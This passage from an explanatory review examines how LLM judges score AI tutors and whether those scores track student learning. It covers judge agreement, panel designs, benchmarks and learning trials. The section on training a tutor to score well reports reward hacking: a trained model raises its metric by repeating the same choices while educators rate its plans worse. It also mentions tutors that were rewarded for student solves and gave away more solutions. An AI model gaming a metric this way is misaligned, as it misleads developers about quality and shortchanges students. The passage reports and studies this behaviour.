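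Shared errors seem to matter most when a criterion is subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. For whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.36 both between two judges and between two humans, but only 0.21 between a judge and a human. For whether the answer met verifiable requirements, the judge-human correlation was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between humans. Averaging more judges moved the scores towards the judges' shared view rather than towards the humans' view. In tutoring, a panel is therefore probably safer for scoring whether the tutor located the student's mistake than for scoring its guidance.

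Using better models as judges may not make their errors more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models.

### When a panel can help

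Using a panel can reduce a bias that only one judge has. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), four of five judges rated their own model's answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other families did. If only one of three judges overrates a tutor, by 12 points, their average overrates it by 4. But the best five-model panel in that study agreed with doctors hardly better than its best member did alone (kappa 0.695 versus 0.694).

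Some panels have done better. *GradeLegal* (2026) reports that groups of graders were more robust than their individual members on long German legal answers. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which simply combining models was not enough, but pairing two models with opposite biases improved the results.

GPT-5 and LoMTL might have opposite biases on mistake identification, since GPT-5 seems too strict and LoMTL gives Yes too readily. Their average pass rate could be closer to the human pass rate than either judge's alone. No one appears to have tested this, and even if the biases cancelled out in the average, there would still be errors on individual replies.

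### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses repeated judging to reduce false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 evaluators, which are LLM judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as giving away too much of an answer or using language above a student's grade level. Analysts review the flagged replies.

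Most of the flags were wrong. When a second model re-examined about 140,000 failures from six months of use, it did not confirm 94% of them. The company then made three changes:

- It ran many of the judges three to five times on each reply, and flagged the reply only if every run failed it.
- It chose the judge model separately for each evaluator.
- It softened most of the rubrics, for example by telling the judge to pass a reply when the violation was a matter of opinion.

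On 2,482 synthetic test cases, these changes together cut the number of flags from 4,002 to 88. Correct flags rose from 24 to 43, or from 0.6% to 49% of all flags. The improvement is large, but the team developed the changes on the same cases. It also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand.

Judging by Rohlfs and colleagues' own records, the improvement probably came more from the rubric changes than from repeated runs. Using three runs instead of one cut flags by about 40% on three evaluators, but the readability evaluator went from flagging 11% of cases to none with a single run.

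Most of the correct flags weren't about teaching either. Thirty of the 43 came from the two evaluators that look for cut-off or malformed replies.

To check that the evaluators still caught serious problems, the team planted 570 synthetic severe failures. The new versions caught all of them, whereas some of the old ones had missed up to 27% of theirs. But the failures were deliberately obvious, and the team dropped borderline cases and any on which human reviewers and LLM judges disagreed, which made a perfect result more likely. Some evaluators were also tested on few cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

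Subtler failures have not been tested, and a rule that every run must agree is likely to miss more of them. If runs are independent and each marks a bad reply as failing 90% of the time, three runs will all do so 73% of the time and five runs 59%. If each run catches a subtler failure only 60% of the time, all five will catch it 8% of the time. MagicSchool puts cases where the runs disagree in a lower-priority list, which suits a team with little time for review.

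Flags for giving too much away fell from about 95 to 3 on the same 2,482 replies, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how well a tutor teaches.

Requiring all the judges to accept a reply before it passes can cause good replies to fail. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if three judges all accepted it. Measured against a human grader's decisions, this rule wrongly failed 76 of 1,000 proofs and wrongly passed 45. A developer has to decide which error is worse before choosing the rule.

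### What to do when judges split

When judges disagree, a developer should check that they did the same task before blaming the models. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study of exams held as chats, Claude Fable 5 gave the same grade as the original GPT-5.2 grader in 35% of 40 cases. The original grader had updated its assessment after each turn, while Claude read the whole transcript at once. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 grade whole transcripts too, they found that the difference came from the procedure, not the model.

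If the judges had the same information and instructions, humans should review the replies they split on. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 91% of items where all nine judges agreed and on 63% of the others. Reviewing every split item would have covered about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but required checking 681 of the 1,000 items. A smaller panel would split less often. In the earlier table, three judges with a correlation of 0.39 split on 29 of 100 replies and are all wrong on another 8, which a review of only the split replies would miss.

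Humans should therefore also label a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree. Otherwise nobody will notice the errors the judges share, and the developer can't correct the tutor's average score for them.

Reviewers should give their own label before they see the judges' scores. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, then rated them again after seeing an LLM judge's scores and explanations. Agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Their ratings also moved closer to the reference scores, but by less when the reference came only from ratings made without AI. Some of the added agreement may therefore reflect the judge's influence.

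When judges give graded scores, the developer needs a rule for what counts as a disagreement. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) accepts the average of three judges only if their scores on a five-point scale are within one point of each other. A tutoring team could use the same rule, but it should have people score the replies whose averages it rejects. Leaving those replies out would remove many of the hardest cases and could make a tutor look better or worse than it is.

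The final report should give each judge's result as well as the average, as *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal writing, does with its four judges. Suppose three judges pass 74%, 66% and 58% of tutor A's replies, and 70%, 65% and 60% of tutor B's. The averages are 66% and 65%, so A seems slightly better. But A leads by 4 points with the first judge and 1 point with the second, and trails by 2 points with the third. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell that the ranking depends on the judge. Even if all three judges gave A the same lead, the spread between their results could not serve as a margin of error, because it would not reflect any mistake they share.

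## Do higher scores mean better teaching?

There is very little evidence that students learn more from tutors with higher scores, mainly because few researchers have checked. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveys 88 studies of conversational AI tutoring. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured how much people learned. Just one of the 10 tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the 88 had other aims, such as building simulated students, so not all of them needed to measure learning.

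Agreement with human raters can't show whether a reply helped a student learn, because raters and judges both work from the text of the reply. Suppose a student has been stuck on a fractions problem for half an hour, and the tutor asks, "What do you think the first step might be?" A teacher and an LLM judge could both rate this question highly because it invites the student to think without giving away the answer. But the student has no idea what the first step is, and closes the chat having learned nothing from the reply.

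### A good hint at the wrong moment

Many rubrics reward the same kind of reply in every situation. For instance, a tutor loses marks under MRBench for revealing the answer, no matter how long the student has been stuck. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, 2026) introduces TutorMoments, a benchmark that tests whether a reply suits the situation. The project, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several partners, uses transcripts of real online tutoring, nearly all in maths, with students in grades 2 to 7.

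Experienced maths teachers marked moments when the tutor should have given support or asked for harder thinking. In one, a student started a new problem and said they didn't need help, but the tutor still went through every step with guiding questions. Those questions would score well on many rubrics, but the teacher who marked this moment called them over-scaffolding, which means giving more help than the student needs.

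The benchmark uses 520 moments, 260 where most teachers wanted support and 260 where most wanted harder thinking, so a tutor that only gives hints will fail half of them. The labels are uncertain, though. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for support, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for harder thinking.

At each moment, the AI tutor receives the conversation so far and writes three turns, with a simulated student replying in between. An LLM judge decides whether the tutor gave support, asked for harder thinking or helped too much. The tutor passes if it did what the teachers wanted without helping too much.

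| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Harder thinking, plain prompt | Support, detailed prompt | Harder thinking, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 21% | 86% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 9% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 22% | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 5% | 77% | 53% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | – | – |

The plain prompt only told the models to use what they knew about great tutoring. The detailed prompt explained when to support a student and when to demand more, which is close to what the judge checks. The large improvement shows that the models can follow such instructions, but not that students would learn more. The human tutors' scores are probably too low, because the teachers had been looking for moments that went badly.

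A tutor can also pass both kinds of moment without adapting, by giving some support and asking for an explanation within the same three turns. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each tutor's mix of actions differed between the two kinds, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 0.18 with either prompt, although its pass rate for harder thinking rose from 21% to 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed slightly fewer moments with the detailed prompt, but its difference rose from about 0.14 to about 0.33, so it adapted more.

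To validate the judge, the researchers compared its labels with teachers' descriptions of what the human tutors had done, using transcripts set aside for this purpose.

| What the tutor did | Share of teachers' cases that the judge found | Share of the judge's cases that teachers had described |
|---|---|---|
| Gave support | 90% | 96% |
| Asked for harder thinking | 55% | 76% |
| Helped too much | 68% | 72% |

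The judge is therefore weakest at recognizing requests for harder thinking, which most other benchmarks neglect. Since a request that the judge misses counts against the tutor, the true pass rates may be somewhat higher than reported, but GPT-5.5's 5% would probably still be low. The validation also covered only human tutors' turns, and the judge was given what the teachers had wanted at each moment. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the judge and the tutor with the best result on harder thinking under the detailed prompt, so that result needs confirming with a judge from another company.

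Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet examined whether tutors that adapt in this way help real students learn more.

### Guidance that students ignore

Even a well-timed hint helps only if the student uses it. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* used GPT-5-mini to score 9,490 chats from nine datasets on student uptake, which is how far students follow the tutor's guidance instead of steering the conversation themselves. Scores run from −1 to +1, and are high when students answer the tutor's question and low when they ignore it and demand the solution.

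| Dataset | Students | Tutor | Average uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathTutorBench | School, some simulated | Human | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | School, real | Human | 0.76 |
| MathDial | School, simulated | Human | 0.75 |
| CoMTA | School, real | AI told to guide | 0.68 |
| PATS | School, simulated | AI told to guide | 0.59 |
| RECIPE4U | University, real | AI told to guide | 0.36 |
| StemChat | University, real | AI told to guide | 0.30 |
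| StudyChat | University, real | AI without teaching instructions | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | University, real | AI without teaching instructions | −0.07 |

The paper treats MathTutorBench, QATD2k, MathDial and PATS as benchmarks and the other five as real-world use. It concludes that benchmarks assume that students cooperate much more than they do in real use, and suggests that students can ignore a chatbot without seeming rude or incapable.

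That is plausible, but the students' age could also explain much of the gap. All five school-level datasets have an uptake above 0.5, and all four university-level ones are below 0.4. CoMTA is the only dataset with both real school students and an AI tutor, but it contains selected examples of effective use, so it can't settle the question.

The uptake scores have also had only a first check. Two people reviewed 282 chats and agreed with 79% of the judge's scores, but they saw each score before deciding whether they agreed with it.

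Ignoring guidance is sometimes harmless. A student who has worked on a problem for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know better than the tutor what to study next. But low uptake can also mean the student is leaving the work to the chatbot. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't replace a measure of learning.

Uptake can still change which tutor is better. Suppose tutor A's hints help 80% of the students who follow them, and tutor B's help 60%. If 40% of students follow A's hints and 70% follow B's, A helps 32% of all students and B helps 42%. A judge that scores only the hints would rate A higher.

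Something similar may have happened in a large programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 10,235 submissions to compare two GPT-4 tutors that gave feedback on students' code. One tutor ran in autumn 2024, and the other, which first looked for likely misconceptions, ran in autumn 2025. GPT-4.1 judged the feedback on the MRBench dimensions and also judged how much of it influenced the student's next edit.

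| Measure | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that gave good guidance | 89% | 90% |
| Replies with a clear next step | 89% | 88% |
| Sentences that influenced the next edit, depending on the assignment | 64% to 74% | 81% to 86% |

Students used more of the 2025 tutor's feedback, although the judge rated its next steps no clearer. The two tutors had different students, which may explain some of the difference in use. Students can also use feedback incorrectly. On the fourth assignment, they correctly applied 60% of the advice they used from the 2024 tutor and 56% of the advice they used from the 2025 tutor.

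Niousha and colleagues also found that how helpful students found the feedback was more strongly associated with their use of it than with the teaching scores. This comparison favours the usage measures, because the two answers that counted as helpful also covered whether the feedback had fixed all the problems. The teaching scores were also noisier. On 20 interactions, the judge's kappas with two humans were 0.65 and 0.44 for teaching quality, but at least 0.67 for the use of feedback. Students may also find feedback helpful without learning from it.

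### Training a tutor to score well

Developers also use scores to improve tutors, for instance by training them to get high scores from a reward model. This training can make a metric unreliable even if it seemed reasonable before. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) tested this with a metric of how well a tutor adapts its teaching to the student.

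In the experiment, a model reads a short description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it makes five choices, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give, so a complete plan contains 25 choices. Each choice has four options, and fixed tables based on learning theories score each option from −1 to +1, depending on the learner's knowledge, goal and circumstances. The metric is the average of the 25 scores.

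Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview planned activities for 2,000 invented learners, and its plans scored +0.29 on average. The researchers picked its 30 lowest-scoring plans for correction and kept its 8 highest-scoring plans unchanged as controls. They couldn't retrain Gemini, so they trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 589 cases, including those 30, to make the highest-scoring choices. Before this training, Qwen's plans for the 30 learners scored about the same as Gemini's and were about as varied.

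Thirty-one people with education degrees rated the original and corrected plans on a scale of 1 to 5. They did not know about the metric or which plans had changed.

| | Metric before | Metric after | Educators' rating before | Educators' rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected plans | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged plans | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

In the first round, the educators rated the plans with the lowest and highest metric scores almost equally, so the metric didn't reflect their view of good teaching even before anyone trained a model on it.

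The corrected plans scored well because they repeated themselves. Suppose the tables give a beginner's activity 0.6 for an explanation, 0.3 for guided practice and −0.2 for independent work. A plan with two explanations, two rounds of practice and one independent task then scores

(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2) / 5 = 0.32.

Five explanations in a row score 0.6. A beginner may need an explanation first, as the table's values imply, but the metric scores each activity separately and treats the student as a beginner in all five, so replacing any explanation with another activity lowers the average. Better values in the table wouldn't solve this, because some option would still score highest and repeating it would still give the highest average.

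The trained model learned to do that. In every plan, including those for 200 learners it had not seen in training, it repeated the same five choices in all five activities. It also stopped adapting one of those choices, the type of mental task, and gave all 200 learners repeated practice. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four raised the overall adaptation score from 0.30 to 0.42, even though the model adapted less.

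Many educators noticed the repetition. When asked for a plan's weakest aspect, they named monotony in about a fifth to a quarter of their comments on the corrected plans, and almost never in their comments on the others. Their average rating was 2.2 when they named monotony and 3.2 when they didn't.

However, even those other responses were well below the original 4.46. Part of the fall may have come from the trained model memorising its explanations. It copied 748 of 750 descriptions word for word from 100 stock phrases that weren't specific to the learner. The educators also never rated the untrained Qwen model. The experiment is still good evidence that a higher score can go with worse teaching, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from repetition.

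Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz also tried two remedies:

- They rescored the plans as if the learner made progress from one activity to the next. The corrected plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, but the metric still didn't prefer the originals, as the educators had.
- They trained other versions of the model to correct only one type of choice and leave the rest varied. These versions achieved at most about a third of the improvement in the metric.

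This metric was a fixed scoring table, not an LLM judge, and it scored lesson plans rather than replies. An LLM judge that reads the whole conversation can mark down a hint for repeating the last one, so repetition isn't always the best strategy. But none of the four usual dimensions measures whether the tutor has tried something new, and a tutor's score is the share of its replies with the desired label. If a judge gives top marks to a guiding question at almost every turn, training will favour a tutor that asks one almost every time, including when the student needs an explanation.

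LLM judges also need to be checked again after a tutor is trained on their scores. Developers normally validate a judge on replies from tutors that haven't been trained this way. Training can then produce replies unlike any in the validation set, and the judge may no longer agree with humans as well as it did before. Adak and colleagues describe a similar problem in training with simulated students, where rewarding tutors for how often the student solved the problem made them give away more solutions.

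### Does the level of help predict exam results?

StudyChat, one of the two university datasets with an average uptake near zero, also includes exam results. The students were taking an introductory AI course and could use a GPT-4o-mini chatbot for their assignments but not in the three exams. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, used the same model to classify 14,637 replies to 203 students on a five-level scale, from no real help to a complete solution. More than 95% of the replies were at the top two levels, with 40% explaining an approach and 55% solving the task.

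They first predicted each student's exam result from earlier grades and the kinds of messages the student had sent. Then they added another predictor, the average level of help the student had received.

| Exam | Students | Variation explained without level of help | Added by level of help | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 147 | 12% | 2.1 points | 0.07 |
| Second | 173 | 30% | 1.1 points | 0.10 |
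| Third | 173 | 24% | 1.0 point | 0.15 |

The level of help added little, and never a statistically significant amount. More help went with slightly better results in the first two exams and slightly worse results in the third.

The level of help may still matter for learning. The students chose what to ask, and those who asked for complete solutions may have differed from the others in ways that their earlier grades don't capture. Suppose complete solutions lower a student's exam result by 3 points, but the students who request them are more motivated and would otherwise have scored 3 points higher than the rest. The data would then show no relationship. The data could just as easily make help look harmful when it isn't, because struggling students may ask for more help and do badly for other reasons.

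The statistical model could also have hidden a real effect. Students tended to ask about concepts after an explanation and to request more writing after a complete solution. The model already included the students' messages, so if explanations improve exam results by prompting students to ask about concepts, it would attribute part of that benefit to the messages instead of the explanations.

The data contain little variation. Only 43 of the 14,637 replies were hints, so the study can't compare a tutor that gives hints with one that gives solutions. The classifier matched the human labels on only 75% of test replies, mostly because it confused explanations with solutions. Such errors make a real relationship between the scores and exam results harder to detect. The scale measures how much help a reply gives, not how good it is, so a rubric that scores quality might predict exam results better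 or worse.

### Testing scores against learning

A randomised trial would avoid the problem of students choosing their own help. Researchers would assign students at random to different tutors and test them without AI help before and after the tutoring. An LLM judge would score all the tutors' replies without seeing the test results. If higher scores mean better teaching, students should learn more from the tutors with higher scores.

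Testing whether higher scores mean better teaching requires comparing learning between tutors. Within one tutor's conversations, students who explain their thinking clearly may receive the best-rated replies, and they might learn more anyway. Randomly assigning students to tutors doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't control what students write. The test therefore needs many tutors, or versions of one tutor that differ only in the quality being scored.

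*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from the LearnLM team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with only part of this design. The trial involved 165 students at five UK secondary schools. Human tutors supervised the AI tutor LearnLM and approved 76% of its messages with almost no changes, and its students did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. But the trial tested only one AI tutor, so it can't show whether a tutor with a higher approval rate would have taught better. The supervisors could also correct weaker drafts before students saw them.

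Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) come much closer in *StudentBench*. They randomly assigned adults, most aged 18 to 24, to spend one hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. The 2,383 participants took tests before and after the hour, modelled on the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and about as much as those with human tutors.

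In a separate study, the researchers had 51 expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems in pairs. They also used a program to check the AI tutors' conversations for six features of good teaching, such as asking the student to explain. The experts' preferences clearly distinguished most of the AI tutors, but a test of learning gains found no significant difference among the 12 used in both the maths and verbal parts (p = 0.755).

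Claude Opus models did particularly well on the teaching scores, but the three Opus tutors came first, sixth and tenth for learning, with gains of 16.0, 13.6 and 12.6 points.

The gains are too imprecise for this result to show that the scores are useless. Each tutor taught about 160 students, so chance alone would give the 12 average gains a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Their actual standard deviation is 1.3, which suggests that the real differences between tutors have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. If so, even a perfect metric would correlate at only about 0.4 with the measured gains. With 12 tutors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a perfect metric would probably not reach significance.

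The trial also can't rule out large differences between individual tutors. Its estimate of the difference between two tutors is uncertain by about 3.3 points either way, which is more than half the total benefit of AI tutoring over watching videos.

Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped some tutors with low teaching scores keep up, because students who got faster replies in the maths part sent more messages and solved more practice problems. Their estimates suggest that this effect is small. Getting replies 10 seconds sooner is associated with about 5 more messages per session. Those extra messages are associated with about 0.27 more correct practice answers, which are in turn associated with a gain of only 0.15 points. The slowest tutor, GPT-5.5 Pro, had the second-highest gain, while the fastest, GPT-5.4 mini, ranked ninth.

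StudentBench doesn't show whether an LLM judge's scores for tutor replies predict learning, because its teaching scores came from experts and from a program with fixed rules. Northcutt and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could have an LLM judge score the conversations. But a new trial of this kind would need about 900 students per tutor, more than five times as many as StudentBench had, to reliably detect a real difference of 2 points between two tutors.
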